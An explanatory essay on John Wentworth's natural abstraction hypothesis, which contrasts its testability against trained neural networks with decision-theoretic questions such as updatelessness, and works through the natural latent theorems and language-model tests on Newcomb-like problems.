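# Testing theories of abstraction against trained neural networks

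## The shift from decision theory to abstraction, and the concepts needed

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries, in which a few numbers stand in for very many, and that many kinds of mind, including humans, come to use these summaries as concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), wrote the standard statement of the hypothesis in 2021. It grew out of agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research that had until then worked mostly on decision theory and related puzzles about ideal reasoners. The shift to abstraction appealed to researchers partly because they could hope to test claims about abstraction against trained neural networks.

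### What agent foundations research asked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a technical agenda in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, on topics from decision theory to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it. MIRI later retitled the agenda, and the field took its name from the new title.

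In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued for the work by analogy with chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon had described ideal chess play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine could finish that search, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence. They asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes one available action better than another, how to reason well about consequences that one lacks the time to compute, and how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

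Soares and Fallenstein's decision theory example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent, although neither can physically influence the other. Standard causal reasoning varies the agent's action while holding the copy's action fixed, so it recommends defection. They wanted a theory that respects the logical link between the two choices, but they did not know how to define that link. A definition would have to settle whether a program counts as a copy if it is written in another language, or if it matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

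They cited Wei Dai's updateless decision theory as one lead. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, and keeps to it afterwards. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this more simply as the agent cooperating with its own past self.

The same agenda contained an early version of the question about abstraction, which Soares and Fallenstein called ontology identification. Suppose a designer wants an agent to produce diamond, and specifies diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The agent's model of the world may have no atoms, only the variables of quantum physics or the states of some computer program. Somebody then has to work out which parts of the model correspond to diamond. This is far harder for goals such as "flourishing humans".

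In *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant regrouped these problems around the observation that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Existing theory dealt with agents they called "dualistic". The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which sits outside its environment, is larger than it, and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same stuff. The full-text version of *Embedded Agency* divides the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

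### How abstraction came first

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth proposed a different order of work, claiming that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". He argued that an agent's map of the world is smaller than the world, so it has to leave things out, but it must still support reliable predictions about something to be useful. By abstraction, Wentworth means leaving out information while keeping the ability to answer some class of questions. For example, a street map of New York omits potholes and water mains, but you can still use it to find the distance from Times Square to the Met.

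Decision theory comes later because an agent uses its map to answer "what if I did this?" questions. A theory of good decisions therefore first needs an account of how hypotheticals on the map correspond to hypotheticals in the world. The question of how an agent should treat its copies can wait. One commenter on the post doubted that this order was safe. The commenter argued that agents that reason about themselves may need a different kind of belief altogether, and that building a theory on the easy case, where the map does not appear in the territory, could lead to the wrong notion of abstraction.

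Wentworth then applied this ordering to decision theory. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), he proposed replacing the question "is this optimal?" with the question of whether a given piece of the world can validly be described as an agent. An observer who describes one of the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma as an agent discards the details of its code. But the other copy has the same code, so the discarded details still carry information about something outside the description, and the abstraction leaks. Describing both copies together as one agent avoids this leak. This resembles the advice that each copy should choose as if for both, but Wentworth admitted a gap in the argument that he found embarrassing. The outcome of the game depends only on what the copies do, and he could not explain why the leak should matter to them.

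The more lasting result of this period was the definition in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (March 2020), where Wentworth proposed that an abstraction keeps whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. An astronomer can treat a distant star as a point with a mass and a position, because the details of its interior make no difference here. In *Public Static* (June 2020) he called two variables far apart when many variables in between mediate any interaction between them, so the distance need not be spatial, and the earlier and later states of one system also qualify.

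By 2022 Wentworth was presenting abstraction as the bottleneck for the whole subject. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he noted that physics contains no fundamental barrier between an agent and its surroundings, so the boundary is an abstraction. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that one can study agents without a theory of concepts. Wentworth granted that physicists had defined force and pressure without such a theory, and that agency might turn out to be the same sort of concept. But researchers were not finding the definition quickly, and he expected that working on abstraction first would be faster. One can reject this research strategy and still accept everything he claims about abstraction.

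### The hypothesis and the gas

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

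He classed the first two as empirical and the third as more mathematical, something for theorems to establish with experiments as a guide.

His main physical example is a gas, pictured as balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. A litre of helium at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms, and a full description needs three numbers for the position of each atom and three for its velocity. Each collision magnifies even minute errors in measuring these numbers, so the measurements soon become useless for predicting where any atom will be. But the total energy *E*, the number of atoms *N* and the volume *V* stay constant, and these three numbers are enough to predict how the gas will behave as a whole. For helium, the pressure is very nearly 2*E*/3*V*, and the temperature is 2*E*/3*Nk*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant.

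The gas illustrates each sub-claim, but not equally well. Physics shows that a small summary exists, and any engineering textbook shows that people use it. However, scientists took a long time to find it, and no conservation law underlies everyday concepts such as "tree" or "promise". Physics does not settle whether a neural network that learned to predict gases would also learn to compute energy, number and volume.

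The summary may also not be natural for every observer. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, argued to Wentworth that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to a mind that cared about the position of one particle. Wentworth replied that such a mind would still want the usual variables to predict the particle's later position, because pressure, temperature and volume summarise, to a very good approximation, what the gas's earlier state reveals about its later one. This holds only if the two moments are far enough apart. Over a short enough interval, the particle's later position depends mainly on its own earlier position and velocity, so a mind that predicts only over very short intervals could have little use for the human summary.

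Wentworth cared about abstraction because of its bearing on human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the microscopic state of the world. If other minds converge on the same concepts, researchers could hope to find those concepts inside an AI system and refer to them precisely. On AXRP, he also made an argument based on how children learn words. A child learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. For images of a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible ways of sorting images into apples and non-apples, and brute-force learning would need some 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> examples to pick out the right one. Children must therefore start with a very short list of candidate concepts. The argument is sound, but the short list might come from the structure of the world or from the structure of the human brain, and an artificial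 mind would share it only in the first case.

### Networks, latent variables and information

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training means showing the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors. The result is a trained network, such as a function that takes in a photograph and returns a probability that it shows a cat.

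A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. They vary with the input, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and replaces any negative result with zero. For the inputs 4 and 1, its activation is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0.

Convergence is a claim about these inner numbers, and good performance alone does not guarantee it. Wentworth's extreme example is a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts everything on the way out. Its answers could be perfect even though its inner numbers look like noise. He expects real training to avoid such solutions because it favours ones that still work after small changes to the weights or the data, but there was no proof of this in 2022.

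A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observables, the variables it predicts. For example, a doctor explains a patient's fever, cough and aching limbs by influenza, which the doctor does not see directly. Wentworth's later theory concerns natural latents, which are latent variables that satisfy two conditions.

Stating those conditions takes three quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities *p*, it is

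*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since an observer can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where the last term is the entropy of *X* that remains, on average, once *Y* is known. Suppose that a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result correctly 90% of the time, whichever side comes up. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit and afterwards it is 0.47, so the report and the coin share 0.53 bits. Independent variables share none. On AXRP Filan and Wentworth discussed a house that broadcasts *The Simpsons* through a directional antenna. Any two patches of air in the beam share a great deal of information, namely the episode, and a patch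 outside the beam shares almost none of it.

With this quantity the idea of information at a distance becomes exact. Let *X* be a system, *Y* anything far away from it, and *S* a summary computed from *X*. The summary is complete if

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *S*) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows *S* learns nothing more about *Y* from the remaining details of *X*. Abstractability is then the claim that for most physical systems a small *S* brings this quantity close to zero.

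The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution *Q* is from another, *P*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*).

The KL divergence is the average loss, in bits per observation, from relying on *Q* when *P* is true. The order of the two distributions matters: mistaking the bent coin for a fair one loses about 0.53 bits per toss, while mistaking a fair coin for the bent one loses about 0.74. Mutual information is a special case, the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Real systems rarely meet a condition exactly, and a KL divergence measures how far they are from meeting it.

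### Useful and unique abstractions

In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 post, John Maxwell distinguished two readings of the hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* (2021) adopted his terms. Under the unique abstraction hypothesis, a given part of the world has one definitive abstraction, and humans and AI systems will converge on it. Under the useful abstraction hypothesis, humans use some of the good abstractions, and there are few enough good ones that an AI system that learns widely will probably learn the human ones too.

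Human cultures are the first test case. Traditional Pacific navigators track a reference island, which may be imaginary, against the stars during a voyage. Western anthropologists had great trouble working out what the method referred to, and the navigators had as much trouble with maps drawn from above. The two groups used different abstractions for the same problem, even though they had the same kind of brain and sailed on the same kind of sea. This counts against the unique version, but much less against the useful version, because both groups may have chosen from the same stock of abstractions according to their tools and purposes.

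Wentworth's view has elements of both. He wrote that people who have never seen snow will have no concept of it, but will recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see some. He expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so a mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but there is no continuous range of almost-tree concepts for it to use instead. In his view, a mind's goals and experience affect which abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available.

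If researchers find a human concept such as "tree" inside one network, that supports the useful version but is not evidence for or against the unique version. If two networks trained on the same data divide it up in different ways, that is evidence against the unique version, but the useful version can still hold as long as the human concepts can be found in both.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's theory, which describes those abstractions mathematically. A hypothesis-level test checks whether different minds arrive at shared concepts, and a theory-level test checks whether Wentworth's mathematical conditions identify those concepts. If two networks agreed closely on concepts that violate the conditions, the result would support his hypothesis and count against his theory.

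## The argument that abstraction can be tested and updatelessness cannot

In his 2021 project introduction, Wentworth called the natural abstraction hypothesis "an empirical claim" and said that researchers still lacked the tools to test it. He planned one kind of experiment for each sub-claim. For abstractability, he would simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether a small summary contains the information that is relevant far away. For human-compatibility, he would check whether people recognise the summaries. For convergence, he would train predictors in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, and look for those abstractions inside the predictors. He hoped the project would produce an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them out in a standard form.

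Wentworth seems never to have drawn the contrast with updatelessness in so many words. He came nearest in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, where he looked for a route to the advice that each copy should choose as if for both, "motivated not prescriptively, but descriptively". The argument below is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Whether an agent should be updateless is a question about what it ought to choose, and no observation of what agents do choose can answer it.
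2. Which abstractions minds converge on is a question of fact.
3. Trained neural networks form abstractions, and researchers can inspect them, so networks supply evidence on that question.
4. Researchers should begin with questions on which evidence can correct them.

It follows that they should work on abstraction before decision theory.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the standard case for updatelessness. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay on tails. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you could not have committed to paying beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again.

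Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has come up tails, paying loses $100 and brings no benefit. An updateless agent pays, because it keeps to the policy that looked best in advance. An agent that takes the toss into account refuses.

Suppose a researcher runs the game 1,000 times with each of two networks, one that always pays and one that always refuses, and the coin comes up heads exactly half the time. The paying network ends with $4.95 million and the refusing network with nothing. A defender of updatelessness takes this as proof. A critic looks only at the 500 rounds that came up tails, because a player who hears Omega's request knows the coin came up tails. In those rounds the paying network lost $50,000 and the refusing network lost nothing. Both totals are correct, and both sides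 could have predicted them before the run. They disagree about which total should matter to an agent that has seen the coin. Neither more rounds nor a complete record of either network's activations would settle this.

Some facts do bear on the case, such as how often beings that reward refusal turn up. A commenter on Nesov's post invented one, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. But using this calculation means judging policies from the standpoint before the toss, which the critic rejects.

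### Newcomb-like tests of language models

The best objection to the first premise is that researchers do give decision problems to trained networks. Most of these problems descend from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a short version. An agent receives box 1 whatever happens, and may also take box 2, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has put a large sum in box 1 only if it predicted that the agent would leave box 2. An agent that takes both boxes will most likely find box 1 empty. But the predictor has already acted, so taking box 2 can only add to what the agent gets. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends leaving box 2, or one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the choice causes and recommends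 taking both boxes, or two-boxing.

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, and his co-authors published a set of such questions for language models in December 2024. The current set, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 probe attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes an example of each. In the capability question, Alice is about to play a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must work out whether she should wear a sleep mask. In the attitude question, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma, and the model must choose whether to cooperate or defect.

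*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, while random guessing scores 40%. The index leaves out the attitude questions. Epoch AI does not score them either, saying that they have no objectively correct answers. The test's makers thus separate skill at reasoning about the theories from the choice between them, as the first premise does.

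*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) describes an informal test in which all seven models one-boxed, whereas two-boxers were the largest group, at about 39%, in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 problems and found that on average 84% of the 5,760 responses favoured EDT. The same models scored 93.8% on EDT questions but only 48.7% on CDT questions, so part of the preference may come from a weak grasp of CDT.

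The informal test also included a variant with only $1,001 in the large box, next to the usual $1,000 in the small one. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is then worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 both calculated these values, but DeepSeek switched to two-boxing while Grok still chose one box. The two sides of the counterfactual mugging debate differ in much the same way, agreeing on the expected values but not on what to do.

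A more serious form of the objection relies on the December 2024 paper, which, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that models were more likely to one-box if they scored higher on the capability questions and on general tests. If better reasoners tend towards one answer, that answer may be right, as we would assume if experts in a field came to agree. But experts' agreement carries weight when they have reached their views independently, and language models learn from overlapping collections of human text. Models would also agree if that text favoured one-boxing or if human raters rewarded it.

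Training can also push the other way. Suppose many copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, and training reinforces the copies that score above average. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever share of the copies cooperates, defectors score at least a point more on average than cooperators. Training therefore favours defection until every copy scores 0, although they would all score 1 if they cooperated. If the model then began to argue for CDT, that would not show that CDT is correct.

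These tests are also a poor measure of updatelessness. An updateless agent one-boxes, but so does an ordinary follower of EDT, who would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging because the coin has already come up tails. The models' answers are also not always consistent. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a copy of themselves less readily than they one-boxed, although the two problems have much the same structure.

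The objection does succeed against a broader version of the first premise. Whether capable learners tend to choose as an updateless agent would is a factual question that researchers can investigate, just as they can investigate whether learners converge on shared concepts. Someone who only wanted to predict the behaviour of AI systems could study decision theory empirically, and would have no reason based on testability to put abstraction first.

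Wentworth himself has used facts about real systems to correct decision theory. On AXRP he discussed the coherence theorems, which he had taken to show that any system nobody can drain of money through a series of trades must maximise expected utility. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, yet they have no single utility function. Suppose the traders in a market collectively hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange one share for the other depends on which traders gained wealth along the way. The theorems rely on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on the path. Wentworth concluded that a mismatch with real agents is a strong hint that the mathematics of ideal agents is wrong. However, his counterexample came from an economic theorem about ideal markets, so even here he did not need a measurement.

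### Whether naturalness is a matter of fact

The second premise treats "natural" as a descriptive word. Even *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticizes the hypothesis, starts from this usage. But defining the word still involves some choices that observation doesn't determine.

One choice is how much information a summary may lose. Energy, number of particles and volume predict the behaviour of a gas well, but if there are draughts in the box, a few numbers describing them will improve the prediction, and more numbers will improve it further, so somebody has to decide where to stop. Another choice is what the summary should help to predict. An observer who cared only about the tenth binary digit of one atom's position an hour from now would have no use for any summary of the gas, because no record of the gas would predict that digit better than a coin toss.

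These choices undermine testing less than the choice of standpoint does in the counterfactual mugging. A researcher can decide in advance that a summary may lose at most 0.01 bits about a given set of distant variables, but she still has to examine her system to find out whether any small summary meets that limit. In the counterfactual mugging, once someone has chosen the standpoint, the answer follows from arithmetic without any further observation.

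A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest of his yearly accounts of his research plans, raised a related worry about human values. The commenter argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind, so they may be much less natural for AI systems than for people. This is a factual claim, which evidence from networks could support or undermine. The natural abstraction hypothesis does not address the separate question of whether an AI system ought to use our concept of love.

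### What would count as failure

The hypothesis by itself is hard to refute. Wentworth does not expect every mind to use every natural abstraction. If one network has a concept and another lacks it, a defender can say that the concept was not natural or that the second network did not need it. To test the hypothesis itself in a way that it could fail, a researcher has to name the concepts beforehand and choose networks that need them.

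She could train networks of several designs to predict the same simulated gases over long intervals, varying the energy from one gas to the next. If all the networks predict equally well but she can recover the energy from the activations of only some, convergence has failed in what ought to be its easiest case. She would first have to show that her method can find energy in a network where she has deliberately put it, since a poor method would give the same result. The other sub-claims can be tested without a network. Abstractability fails if detailed simulations of most systems yield no summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility fails if the summaries are small but do not match any human concept.

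A theory-level test needs the mathematics as well. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, call Wentworth's earlier mathematical description the redundant information hypothesis. His later version uses natural latents, with their conditions of mediation (the observables are independent of one another once an observer knows the latent variable) and redundancy (any single observable is enough to work the latent variable out). For a concept that the networks in question need, there are four possible results:

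| Networks share the concept | Concept meets both conditions | Natural abstraction hypothesis | Natural latent theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| Yes | No | Supported | Contradicted |
| No | Yes | Undecided | Contradicted |
| No | No | Undecided | Weakly supported |

If networks fail to share a concept that meets the conditions, the hypothesis may still be true, because the conditions may pick out the wrong concepts. If they fail to share a concept that violates the conditions, the theory had already classed that concept as unnatural. Either failure counts against the hypothesis only if someone had identified the concept as natural on other grounds, as with energy in the gas. Most published comparisons between networks, including those behind the platonic representation hypothesis (that models grow more alike internally as they improve), cover only the first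 column. Filling in the second requires measuring the conditions directly, and Wentworth's later image-editor project was a step toward that.

A researcher can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth imagines engineers who ensure that the radio signal leaking from a secure device has zero correlation with the signals inside it. An adversary can still learn about those signals from more complicated statistics. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, an adversary could learn nothing about them from the leak. For example, let *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let *Y* = *X*². Their correlation is zero, but their mutual information is about 0.92 bits because *X* determines *Y*. A test of mediation that relied on correlations would miss such a dependence and pass a latent variable that leaves much unexplained.

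### Physical systems and networks

Under the third premise, the evidence comes from trained networks, but Wentworth relied at least as much on ordinary physical systems. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he expects to get feedback by studying "lots of ordinary physical systems" and checking how the mathematics applies to them.

In territory-first work, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suit them, whatever kind of mind is observing. His main example is the gas, with its few conserved quantities. Mind-first work starts with a network trained on images or video of the real world. A researcher works out how the network represents the data, then repeats this with other architectures and datasets. She looks for general laws about how patterns in the data come to be represented in networks, and uses those laws to infer which abstractions the world contains.

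Natural latents came out of the territory-first work. Wentworth acknowledges that they reveal much about which information has to travel between parts of a system and much less about how to represent it. Two networks could hold the same information about the gas but represent it differently. One could track its energy, number of particles and volume, and the other its pressure, temperature and volume, since anyone who knows either set can calculate the other. A researcher looking for a unit that tracks energy might find it in only one of the networks.

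Some of what looks like structure in the territory may also come from human limits. Wentworth wonders why technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, so often consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether this format is natural for high-level descriptions in general. One commenter answered that people can keep track of only a few interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not at −96 °C, because it would need an enormous number of arrows. A mind with a larger working memory might find that diagram useful. Researchers would have to examine other minds to find out, and a territory-first study doesn't include that step.

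In the 2023 plan, Wentworth hoped that the two prongs would meet in a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in a trained or evolved system tend to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment. He also wanted to apply it to questions about agency. For example, a theorist could define a thing that copies itself by asking which structures many kinds of mind would recognise as copies, and then check the answer inside trained networks. Abstraction would then have given the rest of agent foundations a source of evidence. Two years later he still described the mind-first prong as "much more wide open" than the other. The theory had been developed mainly on the side that does not need networks, although networks made the promise of testing attractive.

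### How much evidence helps

The fourth premise is a judgement about research strategy, and a question can deserve priority even if no experiment bears on it. The essay *Agent foundations* says the field studies a real phenomenon almost exclusively with mathematics, and defends this as a harder kind of research that somebody has to do. Cooper and colleagues point out that much of the work on AI risk lacks practical empirical feedback, and they have built a partial substitute. They collected 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, some of them in decision theory, and had experts rate the arguments using a detailed rubric. The experts agree fairly well, so their ratings provide a check on whether an argument about updatelessness is good, though not on whether its conclusion is true.

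Evidence about abstraction also has limits. One commenter on the 2025 plan thought that Wentworth was repeating a mistake Francis Bacon had found in the Aristotelians, who jumped from a few examples to a general theory. Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that theorists can at best learn from empirical feedback that their definitions are bad, not what better ones would be. Some years earlier, he had tested a simple definition of what it means for a physical system to contain a model of the world. He looked for a naive Bayes model, in which one hidden cause explains several separate signs, in equations that describe how the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food. The results were extremely unstable numerically because the definition left too much open. He concluded that the definition lacked some of the constraints people rely on when they think of a bacterium as an agent, but he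 could not tell from the experiment which ones.

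## The natural latent theorems and what they imply for networks

Two minds could make exactly the same predictions about the world without sharing any concept, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address this problem in *Natural Latents*, proving that under certain conditions one model's latent variable must be a function of the other's. Their proof doesn't establish what any actual network has learned, but researchers can use it to decide what to look for.

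### The two conditions

Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be the observables and Λ a latent variable. Mediation holds exactly if

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | Λ).

For example, once you know the bias of a die, the earlier rolls tell you nothing more about the later ones. Redundancy holds exactly if there are functions *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ such that

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = … = *f*ₙ(*X*ₙ).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense if any small patch of its photograph reveals it.

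Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors in bits. Mediation holds to within ε if

*D*( *P*(*X*, Λ) ‖ *P*(Λ) × *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | Λ) ) ≤ ε.

With two observables, this divergence equals *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ), the information they share when Λ is known. Redundancy holds to within ε if *H*(Λ | *X*ᵢ) ≤ ε for every *i*, so each observable almost determines Λ when ε is small.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A complete record of the observables always mediates, and a constant is always redundant. To meet both, a natural latent has to contain all the information that the observables share, and only information that each of them contains. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature very precisely, and the details of distant chunks are close to independent given the temperature.

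### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latent variables over the same observables. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. With two observables, the exact case takes four steps:

1. Fix any value of Λ. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent.
2. Functions of independent variables are also independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent.
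3. By redundancy, both of these are Λ′. A variable that is independent of itself can take only one value, since otherwise learning its value would tell you something about it.
4. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

The approximate case follows the same route. The remaining uncertainty about Λ′ splits into what *X*₁ can still reveal about it and what *X*₁ leaves open:

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) = *I*(Λ′; *X*₁ | Λ) + *H*(Λ′ | Λ, *X*₁).

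The last term is at most the redundancy error. The middle term is at most *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*₂), because *X*₂ almost fixes Λ′, so *X*₁ can say little about Λ′ that it does not also say about *X*₂. Adding these up gives

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′. Small errors in the conditions thus cause only a small error in the conclusion.

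### The guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. They assume each agent's latent variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. If Alice's is also redundant, it is a natural latent, and by the theorem it is a function of Bob's. If Bob's is a natural latent as well, each determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

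Conversely, Alice's latent variable must be a natural latent if it is to be a function of Bob's whatever mediator he chooses. Bob may choose *X*₁ itself, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁, so Alice's latent variable must be a function of *X*₁. He may equally choose *X*₂, so it must also be a function of *X*₂. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees only that Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's. If Alice's latent is the temperature of a gas and Bob's is a full list of the positions and velocities of the atoms in one chunk of it, the guarantee holds even if Bob has no concept of temperature. The converse is also only about what is guaranteed, so two particular networks may still share a concept that is not a natural latent, perhaps because they have the same design. Such a case would count against the natural latent theory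 as a whole, but it would not contradict the theorem.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch almost always has the same median, except when the coin's bias is near ½. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so for about 6% of the possible coins the second batch leaves the first median uncertain by roughly 1 bit. This suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation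 gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch contributes no error, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

Neither variable in the example is a very good natural latent, although the example illustrates the theorem well. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. The exact bias accounts for all of the shared information, but it cannot be determined exactly from any batch. Carol could round the bias, but coarser rounding leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained. More flips would not help much, because they would make her estimate of the bias more precise but also make finer differences in the bias matter.

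Wentworth and Lorell's earlier, looser definition required only that each observable give nearly all the available information about the latent variable, even if some uncertainty remained. The bias comes much closer to meeting this definition, because the second batch adds only about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first provides. But the looser definition gives a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent variable of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof, which left the question open.

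### When natural latents exist

The theorems do not guarantee that a given system has a natural latent. An exact natural latent exists between two observables only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Physical systems come close to this when they conserve one quantity, such as the gas's energy, and scramble everything else.

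Suppose instead that every value of *X*₁ can occur together with every value of *X*₂. Then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) can agree in every case only if both are the same constant, and a constant mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ only if they are independent. This applies to language models, which give every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability above zero. Two related passages of text therefore never have an exact natural latent under a language model's own predictions. Any useful result about such models has to come from the approximate version, whose two errors are difficult to estimate from data.

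### How far networks meet the assumptions

The first assumption is that both agents are Bayesian, each with a joint probability distribution over the observables and latent variables. An image classifier does not fit this assumption because it gives the probability of a label for an image but has no distribution over images. A language model assigns a probability to every text, but it has no predefined latent variables, so a researcher has to decide which activations to treat as Λ.

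The design of some networks ensures mediation. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a single set of activations. The part it has read affects its predictions about the rest only through those activations, so under the network's own predictions, they mediate between the two parts. If Alice has a natural latent over the two parts and the network makes the same predictions as her, its activations must determine her latent variable. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, later tokens can use stored activations from every earlier position. Together, these activations mediate, but they take up at least as much space as the text, and no small group of them has to mediate alone.

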